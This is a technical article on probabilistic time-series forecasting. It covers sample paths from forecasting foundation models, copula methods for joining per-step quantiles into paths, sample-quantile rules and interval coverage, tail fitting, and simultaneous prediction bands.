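Chronos-Bolt, which Amazon released in November 2024, outputs quantiles for many future steps in one evaluation. Amazon reported that it was up to 250 times faster than the original Chronos models of the same size, with 5% lower error. Chronos-2, released in 2025, also outputs quantiles. The quantiles from both models have no sampling error, and training can target them directly.

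PathFM, whose developers include several of the people behind Chronos, brings back sample paths with a moderate amount of computing time. Yao and colleagues timed 288-step forecasts on an Nvidia L4 graphics processor. The smaller PathFM, with 126 million parameters, took 51.6 milliseconds to draw 32 paths for one series, while Chronos-2 took 21.8 milliseconds to produce nine quantiles per step. For 16 series at once, PathFM took 3.2 times as long as Chronos-2. Its developers say that it draws paths in roughly the time of one query to a quantile model. Whether that is true depends on the quantile model, since Google's larger TimesFM-3 took 160 milliseconds for one series.

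The larger PathFM, with 300 million parameters, takes about twice as long as the smaller one. Its skill score for individual steps on fev-bench was 0.4735, against 0.4728 for Chronos-2 and 0.4900 for TimesFM-3, where higher is better. Its score for whole paths, 0.5458, was the highest, but the difference from TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant once the researchers added dependence estimated from each series' history, a shortcut explained in the next section. With that addition, TimesFM-3 scored 0.5446.

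Paths had a clearer advantage in very long forecasts of chaotic systems. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the original Chronos and Chronos-2 on simulated systems and continued 135 of them for 4,096 steps. Chronos-2 was more accurate over the first 64 steps, with a percentage error of 21.1 against 24.8 for the original. But over the long run, its average distance from the systems' true distribution of states was 9.7, compared with 0.4 for the original Chronos and 0.25 for PathFM with ten evaluations. Part of this gap arose because Chronos-2 continued from a single point forecast, which loses variability at every block, while the other two continued from sampled paths.

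Yao and colleagues suspect that chaotic systems amplify the small errors introduced by cutting PathFM from ten evaluations to two, but the same experiment gives mixed evidence for this. At 64 steps, the two-evaluation version's percentage error was about 1.5% higher than the ten-evaluation version's, and the relative gap was no larger at 512 steps. Over 4,096 steps, though, the two-evaluation version's distance from the true distribution was 26% greater.

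### Independent draws stored as paths

The neural networks in Darts draw each value in a block of output separately, so their samples can look like paths even though the steps within a block are independent of each other. This applies to quantile forecasts as well as forecasts that use a normal distribution, because the code draws a separate random probability level for each step and component. The Darts prediction loop feeds values back to the network only after a block is complete.

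A 24-hour forecast from a model with 24-hour blocks therefore has no feedback. With eight-hour blocks, the second block depends on the first, but the hours within each block remain independent given what the network has read. Darts' *Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT)*, a page on a model that uses quantiles by default, recommends requesting many samples to get meaningful results. More samples improve the estimates for each hour but don't make the hours depend on one another. Monte Carlo dropout, an option that randomly switches off parts of the network for each sample, can create some dependence because it shifts the forecasts for a whole block together.

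Sampling each hour independently can make intervals for averages much too narrow. Suppose each hour's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the correlation between two hours is 0.9 raised to the number of hours between them. The average temperature over 24 hours then has a standard deviation of 1.42 °C. Independent draws from the same hourly distributions give 0.41 °C, so an interval for the daily average would be less than a third of the correct width.

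Yao and colleagues measured this effect on real series. They took 128 PathFM paths for each forecast and shuffled the values at each time step among the paths. The whole-path score fell from 0.552 to 0.467, although any check on individual time steps would have given the same result.

Users can check for this problem by correlating the members' values at two neighbouring steps. With 100 members, a correlation within about 0.2 of zero is consistent with independent draws. If the errors of past forecasts persisted from one hour to the next, such a low correlation suggests that the values were drawn separately at each step.

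### Scenarios with explicit probabilities

Dai and colleagues object that sampled paths come without probabilities, that a small set can miss rare outcomes, and that every extra path requires more computation. They presented an alternative, TimePrism, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It outputs 625 scenarios and a probability for each.

TimePrism splits the history into a trend and a seasonal pattern. One linear layer produces 25 continuations of the trend, another produces 25 of the seasonal pattern, and adding each trend to each seasonal pattern gives the 625 scenarios. A third layer assigns the probabilities. In training, the scenario closest to the actual outcome receives nearly all of the correction, and the probability layer learns to predict which scenario that will be. Ideally, each scenario becomes the average of the futures closest to it, and its probability is the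 chance that the future falls in that group.

The lack of explicit probabilities is a weak objection to sampling. Each of m samples has weight 1/m, so a user finds the probability of an event by counting the samples in which it occurs. With TimePrism the user adds up unequal weights, which is hardly more direct. TimePrism also assigns probabilities to each component separately, so a scenario for the eight exchange rates has one probability per currency but no joint probability for all eight.

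The second criticism is correct for small samples. A set of 100 samples has a 37% chance of missing a 1% event, while a model with explicit probabilities can include a rare scenario and give it a weight of 1%. To test coverage, Dai and colleagues measured the distance between the outcome and the closest path in each set. This comparison favours TimePrism, because it had 625 scenarios against 100 samples for the other models and its training minimizes almost the same distance. They acknowledge that the measure isn't a proper scoring rule. A version with only 16 scenarios provides better evidence, since it still came closer to the outcome than every other model's 100 samples on three of five datasets.

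Dai and colleagues also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole predictive distribution; lower is better. TimePrism had the best CRPS on four of the five datasets. A version with only one scenario, which expresses no uncertainty, still beat every sampling model on solar power (0.199 against 0.236 for the best of them) and on exchange rates. So much of TimePrism's lead on these two datasets may come from a better central forecast, although increasing the scenarios from one to 625 improved the solar score to 0.085. The lead also depended on how much history TimePrism received. With about as much as its rivals had, its solar score worsened from 0.084 to 0.224 in a single run, about level with the best rival's 0.222.

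TimePrism uses 510,000 operations to generate all 625 scenarios, compared with 19 billion for 100 TimeGrad paths. The difference is partly due to network size, because TimePrism has only three linear layers. DeepAR, which is also small, could draw about 17 paths with the same 510,000 operations.

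## Can joint paths be rebuilt from separate per-step distributions?

Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 produce a separate set of quantiles for each time step. By Sklar's theorem, any copula can join them into paths, so the user has to choose one. Users usually take the dependence between time steps from a simple formula, past observations, or another ensemble that already contains joint paths.

### Drawing from a Gaussian copula

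A *Gaussian copula* takes its dependence from a joint normal distribution but leaves the marginals unchanged, so they can still be skewed or heavy-tailed. *Deep Generative Quantile-Copula Models for Probabilistic Forecasting* (Wen and Torkkola, 2019) describes how to draw from one. The program needs a matrix R with a correlation for each pair of steps, and it draws each path as follows.

1. Draw one independent standard normal value for each step.
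2. Multiply the list of values by L, the lower-triangular matrix for which LLᵀ = R. The results have the correlations in R.
3. Apply the standard normal CDF to each result, which turns it into a probability level between 0 and 1.
4. Look up the quantile at that level in the step's own forecast.

Suppose a shop has these demand forecasts for two days and assumes a correlation of 0.8.

| Level | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
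|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 80 | 86 | 91 | 95 | 100 | 106 | 113 | 122 | 136 |
| Day 2 | 82 | 89 | 94 | 99 | 104 | 110 | 118 | 128 | 144 |

With two days, the multiplication keeps the first value, z₁, and replaces the second with 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂, where 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²). If the independent draws are 1.0 and −0.5, the correlated values are 1.0 and 0.5, and the normal CDF turns them into levels of 0.841 and 0.691. The day 1 level is 41% of the way from 0.8 to 0.9, so interpolating between the 80% and 90% quantiles gives a demand of 122 + 0.41 × 14, or about 127.8. The same calculation gives 117.3 for day 2.

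Without the multiplication, the level for day 2 would have been 0.309 and demand 94.4, so a slow day would have followed a busy one. Over many paths, demand on day 2 has the same distribution either way. The 0.8 is the correlation between the normal values, and the correlation between the two days' demand can differ.

### The tails are an assumption

Linear interpolation is usually good enough between neighbouring quantiles. The rule for filling in the tails matters more, because nine quantiles from 10% to 90% leave a fifth of the probability outside their range.

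Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, first sort the quantiles, because a network's 60% quantile can come out higher than its 70% quantile. For levels u above 0.9, they then use

Q(u) = q₀.₉ + (q₀.₉ − q₀.₈) × log₂(0.1/(1 − u)),

where q₀.₈ and q₀.₉ are the 80% and 90% quantiles. Each time the chance of a higher value halves, the quantile rises by the gap between those two. For day 1 the gap is 14, so the 95% quantile is 150 and the 99% quantile is about 182. A normal tail through the same two quantiles would put the 99% quantile at 169, and the rule in Darts, which never goes past the outermost quantile, would put it at 136. All three tails are consistent with the nine quantiles.

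The lower tail also needs an assumption. The matching formula that Choi and colleagues use has no lower bound, so it can produce negative values for a quantity such as sales.

Tails can matter more for whole paths than for single steps. If 24 steps are independent, 92% of paths exceed the 90% quantile at least once, so the estimated peak can depend heavily on the rule used for the tail. For risks beyond the 1% or 99% level, Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider retraining the model on those levels more reliable than extrapolating.

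### Taking the order from a raw ensemble

Weather forecasts often cover too many quantities for a correlation matrix. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, give the example of five weather variables on a 500 × 500 grid, at ten heights and 72 forecast times. That makes 900 million quantities and about 4 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

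Forecasters have an ensemble of physical simulations, which captures much of the dependence between these quantities. But its values are often biased or too close together, so forecasters correct each quantity's distribution separately. Sampling the corrected distributions independently then loses the dependence.

*Ensemble copula coupling* restores the dependence between quantities by sorting. For each quantity, it takes as many evenly spaced quantiles from the corrected distribution as the raw ensemble has members. It then gives the highest quantile to the member with the highest raw value, the second highest to the member with the second highest, and so on.

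In this example, a five-member ensemble is too cold. The corrected distribution for both hours is normal with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, so the five corrected values for each hour are 16.1, 17.1, 18.0, 18.9 and 19.9. Each cell shows the temperatures at 2 p.m. and 3 p.m.

| Member | Raw ensemble | Corrected, in random order | Corrected, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.1, 14.8 | 18.9, 19.9 | 17.1, 17.1 |
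| B | 17.0, 17.2 | 16.1, 18.0 | 19.9, 19.9 |
| C | 14.2, 14.1 | 18.0, 16.1 | 16.1, 16.1 |
| D | 16.3, 15.9 | 19.9, 17.1 | 18.9, 18.0 |
| E | 15.6, 16.4 | 17.1, 18.9 | 18.0, 18.9 |

Reordering keeps the same five values for each hour but widens the range of the members' two-hour averages, from about 17.0 to 19.4 °C in random order to 16.1 to 19.9 °C after reordering.

Schefzik and colleagues tested the method on a year of two-day forecasts from the 50-member European ensemble. They used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once; lower is better. For air pressure in Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg together, the score was 1.473 with independent corrected values and 1.428 after reordering evenly spaced quantiles of the corrected distributions. Reordering random draws from those distributions instead gave 1.454. For temperature, reordering made almost no difference (1.929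 against 1.927), because temperature errors in cities at least 250 km apart were nearly unrelated.

The reordered ensemble can have only as many members as the raw ensemble. The method also assumes that the simulator gets the dependence right, so if the simulator moves every storm too slowly, the reordered members will have the same error.

### Taking the order from past weather

Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2004) introduced the *Schaake shuffle* for temperature and precipitation forecasts. It uses the same reordering but takes the ranks from past observations. To make 50 members, the program picks 50 past dates and looks up the weather that followed each one. If the third date had the highest 2 p.m. temperature of the 50, the third member gets the highest forecast value for 2 p.m.

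The Schaake shuffle doesn't require a raw ensemble, and the number of members is limited only by the length of the record. However, the weather on the past dates may have been very different from the forecast. *A method for preferential selection of dates in the Schaake shuffle approach* (Scheuerer, Hamill and colleagues, 2017) describes a California rainfall forecast from January 2010 that was nearly dry for 66 hours and then unusually wet. The standard shuffle ordered the forecast values in both periods by the rainfall on the same dates in the previous 11 years. Most of that rainfall was heavier than the forecast for the first period and lighter than the forecast for the second, so the resulting paths may not be physically realistic.

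Scheuerer and colleagues instead chose past dates on which the observed values resembled the corrected forecast. In four California river basins, this produced better weather forecasts, and better streamflow predictions based on them, than the standard shuffle. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) describes a method that uses dates on which the ensemble forecast resembled the current one, so it can only use dates with an archived forecast.

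Neither the shuffle nor ensemble copula coupling is always better. According to *Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (2015), the only direct comparison at that time favoured the shuffle in many settings but not all, and it used a raw ensemble of just 11 members. Lakatos (2026) reports in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* that later studies haven't found a consistent winner either.

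Lakatos proposes searching for a good order. The search starts with ranks from 50 past observations, swaps two ranks at a random weather station, and keeps the swap if it improves the score of past forecasts. This score is a mixture of the energy score and the variogram score, which compares forecast and observed differences between pairs of quantities. On German wind and temperature forecasts from 2016, the optimized order beat the strongest existing methods by 1.1% to 2.0% on the energy score and by 5.5% to 8.0% on the variogram score. Part of this lead may come from optimizing the same two scores, although on earlier dates.

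### A copula with one parameter

Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, applied a Gaussian copula to the foundation models Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and TiRex. They set the correlation between steps i and j to ρ^|i − j|, so ρ alone determines the whole correlation matrix. With ρ = 0.8, for example, steps three apart have a correlation of 0.51. They estimated ρ for each series as the correlation between consecutive past values.

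They drew ten paths per series on 16 public datasets and compared them with autoregressive sampling from the same models. On one of these datasets, M4 Daily, which has 4,227 series and a 14-day horizon, the copula was 3.7 times as fast as autoregressive sampling with Chronos-Bolt, 72.4 times with TiRex and 100.4 times with TimesFM. Ten autoregressive paths of 14 steps take 140 network evaluations, while the copula needs one evaluation for any number of paths.

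The faster paths generally had comparable or better variogram scores than autoregressive paths, and on M4 Daily they also had better CRPS at individual steps, especially at longer horizons. Baron and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding the errors that build up when a model uses its own draws as input. In one example, a series rose along a nearly straight line, but autoregressive paths often left the line or suddenly grew exponentially.

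That explanation is plausible, but the tail rule may also have contributed. About one draw in five falls outside the range of the nine quantiles, so an autoregressive path repeatedly feeds values from an assumed tail back into the network. A copula path uses the same tails, but an extreme value at one step doesn't change the marginal forecast for the next.

Baron and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict ρ from a series' recent history. The best network improved the variogram score on three of four test datasets. Adding a second parameter to the correlation formula didn't help.

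### How much does dependence improve the forecast?

Choi and colleagues compared dependent paths with independent draws on 14 forecasting tasks, which had 3 to 28 components and 8 to 168 time steps. They used Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 without further training. For each component and step, they computed one list of evenly spaced quantiles and gave it to every method. The methods differed only in how they assigned these values to paths, so any difference in the scores comes from dependence alone.

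They used Baron and colleagues' formula for dependence across time, and the correlations between past values at the same time for dependence across components, which they call channels. They also tested both together, as well as a version of the Schaake shuffle that takes its ranks from earlier stretches of the same series. The table shows the average improvement over independent draws with 100 paths.

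| Source of dependence | Variogram score across time | Variogram score across components | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula across time | 21.6% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Correlations across components | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| Both | 21.6% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Ranks from past stretches | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

The zeros result from the design. For example, linking a component's steps to each other doesn't change how two components relate at the same hour.

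Modelling dependence across time also improved the CRPS for the highest value anywhere in the forecast, by 24.6% with the time formula and by 26.1% with both kinds of dependence. These gains are larger than one would expect from the energy score alone.

All three models can use the history of every component when they forecast one of them, but this doesn't make their draws joint. Even when the forecasts used every component's history, adding both kinds of dependence to ten paths improved the variogram score across time by 17% to 22%, depending on the model.

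A rough value of ρ was enough. Setting ρ to 0.9 for every series improved the variogram score across time by 20.3%, while estimating it from each series' history improved the score by 21.5%, a difference within the margin of error. A value of 0.5 improved the score by only 7.3%, and 0.99 by 14.6%. The details mattered more for dependence across components. When the researchers randomly reassigned the estimated correlations to other pairs of components, the variogram score across components was worse on 12 of the 14 datasets.

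These results help explain why TimesFM-3 came so close to PathFM's whole-path score once it had dependence estimated from history.

### Where the added dependence can be wrong

The correlation between a series' past values differs from the correlation between its future values given what the forecaster already knows. In a random walk, the values h and k hours ahead have a correlation of √(h/k), where h is smaller than k. For hours 1 and 24, this is 0.20. But consecutive past values in a long random walk have a correlation close to 1, and if the estimate is 0.99, the copula gives hours 1 and 24 a correlation of 0.79.

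Even so, the copula is much better than drawing each hour independently. With the correct hourly marginals, it makes the standard deviation of the 24-hour average about 11% too large, while independent draws make it 75% too small. This may be why a crude formula did so well in Choi and colleagues' tests.

The dependence seen in past data may also change. Two currencies that have moved separately for years may fall together in a crisis, and neither a correlation nor a set of ranks from the calm years would show that risk. Short histories are also a problem for the shuffle. A series with 73 weeks of data has only 66 overlapping eight-week stretches, so 100 paths have to reuse some of them.

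Choi and colleagues' combined formula also can't represent delays between components. It multiplies the correlation between two components by ρ^|i − j|, which is the same whichever component comes first. If rain raises a river three hours later, the formula still gives rain at 2 p.m. and the river at 5 p.m. the same correlation as the river at 2 p.m. and rain at 5 p.m.

A Gaussian copula can also underestimate the risk that extremes occur together. If demand on two days has a correlation of 0.8 and day 1 exceeds its 95% quantile, day 2 has a 50% chance of exceeding its own under this copula. The chance falls to 38% for the 99% quantiles and 26% for the 99.9% quantiles, and it approaches zero as the quantiles become more extreme. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest the Student-t copula where joint extremes matter. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, a setting that controls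 how often extremes coincide, the chance levels off at about 49%. Choosing between the two copulas from data is difficult because a short history contains few joint extremes.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that better scores don't show that a method has found the true dependence. Many copulas can give similar scores, and the paper's fixed value of 0.9 did almost as well as separate estimates for each series. Some failures don't show in the average results. On weekly new COVID-19 cases in the UK, the variogram score across components was 9.1% worse with both kinds of dependence than with independent draws.

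On daily air-quality data, both variogram scores improved, by 4.6% across time and 16.4% across components. But the CRPS for the average over all components and days was 98% worse than with independent draws. The dataset had only three test forecasts per model, so the size of this loss is uncertain. Still, a good variogram score doesn't guarantee an accurate total or average, so a user who needs either should test it on past forecasts.

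## How are prediction intervals read off samples, and how accurate are they?

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. To get a 90% interval from sample paths, a user sorts the m values of the quantity of interest, such as total demand for a week, and usually takes the 5% and 95% quantiles. Both quantiles are estimates, so the interval can be too narrow even when the paths come from the correct distribution.

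### Software rules for sample quantiles

The 95% quantile of 20 samples falls near the two largest, but its exact value depends on the program. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017) compares nine common rules, which Hyndman and Fan catalogued in 1996. Three use rounding, so they return either a sample or the average of two neighbouring samples, and the other six interpolate between neighbours.

Suppose the 19th of 20 sorted temperatures is 20.8 °C and the 20th is 21.8 °C. The table shows the 95% quantile under four of the rules. A position of 19.05 is 5% of the way from the 19th sample to the 20th.

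| Rule | Position of quantile p among m samples | Position for p = 0.95, m = 20 | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (linear) | 1 + (m − 1)p | 19.05 | 20.85 °C |
| 2 (averaged) | mp rounded up, or the midpoint of two samples if mp is whole | 19.5 | 21.30 °C |
| 8 (median-unbiased) | (m + 1/3)p + 1/3 | 19.65 | 21.45 °C |
| 6 (Weibull) | (m + 1)p | 19.95 | 21.75 °C |

Rule 7 is the default in the statistics language R and in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays. SAS, a commercial statistics package, uses rule 2.

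The rules differ because they assign different probability levels to the same sample. In Eurostat's *Detailed algorithms*, the level of the k-th smallest of m samples is (k − 1)/(m − 1) under rule 7, (k − 1/3)/(m + 1/3) under rule 8, and k/(m + 1) under rule 6. The largest of 20 samples is therefore the 100% quantile under rule 7, the 96.7% quantile under rule 8 and the 95.2% quantile under rule 6. Rule 7 leaves no probability above the largest sample, although the next draw could be higher.

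### The chance of landing between two samples

Suppose that the m samples and the outcome are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Nothing distinguishes the outcome from the other m draws, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1. In other words, the sorted samples divide the number line into m + 1 gaps, including the open-ended ones at either end, and the outcome has the same chance of landing in each. There are k − j gaps between the j-th and the k-th sample, so

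P(outcome between the j-th and k-th samples) = (k − j)/(m + 1).

With 19 samples, the range from the lowest to the highest has an 18/20 = 90% chance of containing the outcome, whatever the shape of the distribution.

By the same argument, the outcome has a k/(m + 1) chance of being at or below the k-th sample. In *Bringing closure to the plotting position controversy*, Makkonen concludes that all other formulas for this probability should be abandoned. Makkonen and Pajari (2014) apply the argument to the quantile rules in statistical software in *Defining Sample Quantiles by the True Rank Probability*. Their argument would leave only rule 6, but Hyndman and Fan recommended rule 8.

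The disagreement is partly about what a sample quantile is for. Rule 8 is designed to give an estimate that is equally likely to be above or below the true quantile. Over many sets of 20 draws, the true level of the largest sample averages 95.2%, but its median is 96.6%, so one formula can't match both. For a prediction interval, the average matters because it equals the chance that the interval contains the outcome.

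### How much the default rule falls short

For a 90% interval, the linear rule puts the two ends 0.9(m − 1) positions apart. Dividing by m + 1 gives the expected coverage, 0.9(m − 1)/(m + 1). This is exact for a uniform distribution, where moving halfway from one sample to the next also covers half the probability between them. For other distributions it is usually a close approximation. With 20 samples and a normal distribution, the true expected coverage is a fraction of a percentage point higher.

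| Samples | Expected coverage of a "90%" interval | Of a "95%" interval | From lowest to highest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 94.8% | 99.8% |

Small samples are common in practice. AutoGluon, an open-source machine-learning library, has used 20 samples for Chronos by default. An example on Amazon's web page *Chronos-T5 (Small)*, which covers one version of the original Chronos, applies NumPy's default quantile rule to the sample paths at 10% and 90% and labels the result an 80% prediction interval. With 20 samples, an interval built this way would contain about 72% of outcomes even if the model's distribution were perfect. A user who found 72% coverage on past data might wrongly conclude that the model was overconfident.

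According to SAS, the choice of quantile rule typically makes little difference with 100 or more observations, although extreme quantiles can still differ. Prediction intervals depend on those extreme quantiles. With 100 samples, the linear rule's 98% interval has an expected coverage of 96.1%, so outcomes fall outside it about twice as often as they should.

The simplest correction is rule 6, which is `method="weibull"` in NumPy and `type = 6` in R. It puts the ends 0.9(m + 1) positions apart, so the expected coverage is 90% for a uniform distribution and close to 90% for most others. The user can also choose m so that both ends fall exactly on samples. With 99 samples, the range from the 5th to the 95th has an expected coverage of exactly 90% for any continuous distribution. The same is true of the range from the 50th to the 950th of 999 samples.

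Neither correction helps if there are too few samples. The widest possible range, from the lowest sample to the highest, covers (m − 1)/(m + 1), so a 95% interval needs at least 39 samples and a 99% interval at least 199. For a 95% interval from 20 samples, the positions required under rule 6 are outside the list, so NumPy uses the lowest and highest samples, which cover only 90.5%.

These percentages are averages over many sets of samples, and the coverage of any one interval can be higher or lower. That coverage follows a beta distribution, which the MIT lecture notes *Order Statistics, Quantiles, and Sample Quantiles* derive by counting how many samples fall below a given value. The range from the lowest to the highest of 20 samples has a 7% chance of a true coverage below 80%. For a 90% interval, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points with 100 samples and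 1 point with 1,000.

### The standard error of a quantile

A user may also want to know how far an estimated quantile is likely to be from the true one. For large m, the standard error of the p-quantile is

√(p(1 − p)/m) / f(q),

where q is the true quantile and f(q) is the probability density there. The numerator is the standard error of the share of samples below q. Dividing by the density turns this error in probability into an error in degrees or millimetres. Where the density is low, samples are far apart, and a small error in probability becomes a large error in value.

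With 100 samples from a standard normal distribution, the standard error is 0.13 for the estimated median, 0.21 for the 95% quantile and 0.37 for the 99% quantile. In the running temperature example, where the standard deviation is 2 °C, the estimated 99% quantile would typically be off by about 0.75 °C.

Tempest, Craig and Brehmer (2023), in *Convergence of forecast distributions in a 100,000-member idealised convective-scale ensemble*, tested the formula on a simplified model of clouds and rain that runs fast enough to produce 100,000 members. They repeatedly drew smaller ensembles from the full set and measured how much each quantile varied. For quantiles from 1% to 99%, the variation eventually shrank in proportion to 1/√m, as the formula predicts, but more extreme quantiles needed more members to reach this rate. The 99.9% quantile was still so erratic that they were unsure whether it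 had reached that rate.

In this model, quantiles near the middle of a distribution were sometimes harder to estimate than extreme ones. The height of the fluid layer, which indicates whether there is a cloud, had a distribution with two peaks. Estimates were very uncertain around the 40% quantile, which fell in the trough between the peaks, where there were few ensemble members.

In the weather ensemble from *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), 18% of 7,424 members exceeded a threshold for extreme weather. A subset of 58 members gave a similar estimate, 17%, but with about ten times the sampling uncertainty.

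Operational ensembles often have 20 to 50 members, so forecasters need a way to tell whether the formula applies at that size. Tempest and colleagues suggest resampling the existing members with replacement to make 100 new ensembles, then checking whether the uncertainty shrinks with 1/√m in all of them. If it does, forecasters can extrapolate to estimate how much additional members would help. But this check can mislead, as it did at the 30% quantile of height, where small ensembles appeared to follow the pattern because they had too few members to reveal the two peaks.

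### Fitting a normal distribution to the samples

A user can estimate the 99% quantile by fitting a normal distribution to all the samples and adding 2.326 fitted standard deviations to the fitted mean, instead of reading the quantile from the largest few samples. If the true distribution is normal with standard deviation 1, the standard error of this estimate is √((1 + z²/2)/m), where z is the standard normal quantile and m is the number of samples. With 100 samples, the standard error is 0.15 at the 95% quantile and 0.19 at the 99% quantile. Without a fit, it would take about 376 samples to estimate the 99% quantile as accurately.

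The fitted interval also comes closer to its stated coverage of 90%. With 20 samples, the fitted mean plus or minus 1.645 fitted standard deviations contains about 87.5% of outcomes, compared with just under 82% for the linear rule. A multiplier of 1.77, which allows for the uncertainty in the fitted mean and standard deviation, raises the fitted interval's coverage to 90%.

All of this depends on the normal being the right family. Suppose the true distribution is a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled so that its standard deviation is also 1. It has a taller peak and heavier tails than the normal. Its 99% quantile is 2.62, while a normal with the same mean and standard deviation has 2.33. The normal's estimate is therefore 0.30 too low, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce this error.

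| | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Truth normal, 100 samples: standard error of the sample quantile | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Truth normal, 100 samples: standard error of the fitted normal | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Truth Student t: permanent error of the normal | 0.29 too high | 0.30 too low |
| Truth Student t, 100 samples: standard error of the sample quantile | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Truth Student t, 1,000 samples: standard error of the sample quantile | 0.09 | 0.31 |

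The sample quantile's standard error falls below the normal's permanent error at about 94 samples for the 95% quantile and about 1,080 for the 99% quantile. With fewer samples, the normal can be more accurate even though it is the wrong distribution. This holds up to larger sample sizes in the tails, although the normal is most wrong there. The comparison slightly favours the normal because it ignores the error in the fitted mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation is especially hard to estimate here, since a few extreme draws can dominate it.

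A 90% interval from the fitted normal would be too wide and a 98% interval too narrow, so a check at the 90% level could make the forecast look too cautious even though its extreme quantiles are too low.

Tempest and colleagues used parametric fits in their cloud model to predict how uncertain each quantile would be in a larger ensemble. For wind, whose distribution was nearly normal, fitting a normal to 50 members worked well, and much better than smoothing them with kernel density estimation. A gamma distribution, which allows for skew, gave reasonable results for rain. For height, they fitted a mixture of two normals, but 50 members were too few to locate the trough between the peaks, and the fit placed it about 15 percentage points from its true quantile level.

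### Fitting only the tail

Tail fitting is a compromise between counting samples and choosing a formula for the whole distribution. The user picks a high threshold u, keeps only the samples above it, and fits a *generalized Pareto distribution* to them:

P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ controls how quickly the probability falls just above the threshold, and the shape ξ controls how it falls further out. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit; if ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum. At ξ = 0 the tail declines exponentially, as in the tail rule that Choi and colleagues used for quantile forecasts. The tail of a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom corresponds to ξ = 1/3.

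This formula has a theoretical justification that a normal fit lacks. For most common continuous distributions, the tail above a threshold approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises.

If a share ζ of the samples exceeds a threshold u, the p-quantile in the tail is u + (σ/ξ)[(ζ/(1 − p))^ξ − 1], where σ and ξ are the scale and shape of a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the excesses over u. For example, if 50 of 1,000 simulated rainfall totals exceed 20 mm and σ is 5 mm, the extreme quantiles depend heavily on ξ.

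| Shape ξ | 99.9% quantile | 99.99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (maximum of 70 mm) | 36 mm | 43 mm |
| 0 | 40 mm | 51 mm |
| 0.1 | 44 mm | 63 mm |

With 50 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so the data couldn't reliably distinguish these three rows. With 100 samples, perhaps five would exceed a suitable threshold, so tail fitting is of little use.

Fitting the tail works better with very large ensembles. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) generated 10,560 years of daily weather with ACE2, a neural network that imitates a climate model. They did this in 12 runs of 880 years each, and each run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor. For every grid cell in the contiguous United States, they fitted the tail using thresholds that kept between 39 and 3,857 of the wettest days.

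A low threshold biases the fit by including ordinary wet days, which don't follow the tail formula, while a high one increases sampling error by leaving few days to fit. For rainfall, keeping 499 days, or about one in 7,700, was a good compromise. The estimates of the 1-in-1,000-year and 1-in-10,000-year daily totals closely matched quantiles counted directly from the ensemble. With lower thresholds, the estimates were somewhat too high. The direct count for the 1-in-10,000-year total is very uncertain because each grid cell should have only about one such day in 10,560 years, but agreement across many cells is still informative.

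A more common method fits the related generalized extreme value distribution to each year's largest value. For rainfall, this produced severe overestimates, especially in the wettest places. Fitting it to the maximum of each block of five or more years fixed the problem. For temperature, both methods worked with any threshold.

With 499 days, the standard error was generally below 15% of the estimate for rainfall, even for a 1-in-100,000-year event, and nearly always below 5% for temperature. These figures cover only sampling error. More than half of the grid cells had a negative ξ for rainfall, which implies a maximum possible daily total, whereas earlier studies generally found heavy tails. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that those studies may have used thresholds that were too low, but acknowledge that ACE2's rainfall may have a lighter tail than real rainfall.

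### Bands for the whole path

Software often plots the intervals for successive steps as a shaded band. The chance that the whole path stays inside the band is usually lower than the stated probability for each interval. In the shop example, where demand on each of two days is normal, the chance that both days fall inside their 90% intervals is 81% if the days are independent, 85% if their correlation is 0.8, and 90% only if the two demands are always equal. For 24 independent hours, the chance is 0.9^24, or 8%.

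Economists face the same problem, with the same arithmetic, when they put confidence bands around an estimate of how an effect develops over time. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) reports that 95% bands computed separately for each of eight steps contained the entire curve only about 63% to 68% of the time. Widening each band from ±1.96 to about ±2.75 standard errors restored 95% coverage of the entire curve.

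A *simultaneous band* should contain the whole path with the stated probability. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe how to build one from sample paths.

1. For each step, compute a centre and a scale from the paths, such as the mean and the standard deviation.
2. For each path, divide its distance from the centre at every step by that step's scale, and keep the largest result.
3. Sort these m largest deviations and take their 90% quantile, c.
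4. Draw the band at the centre plus or minus c times the scale at every step.

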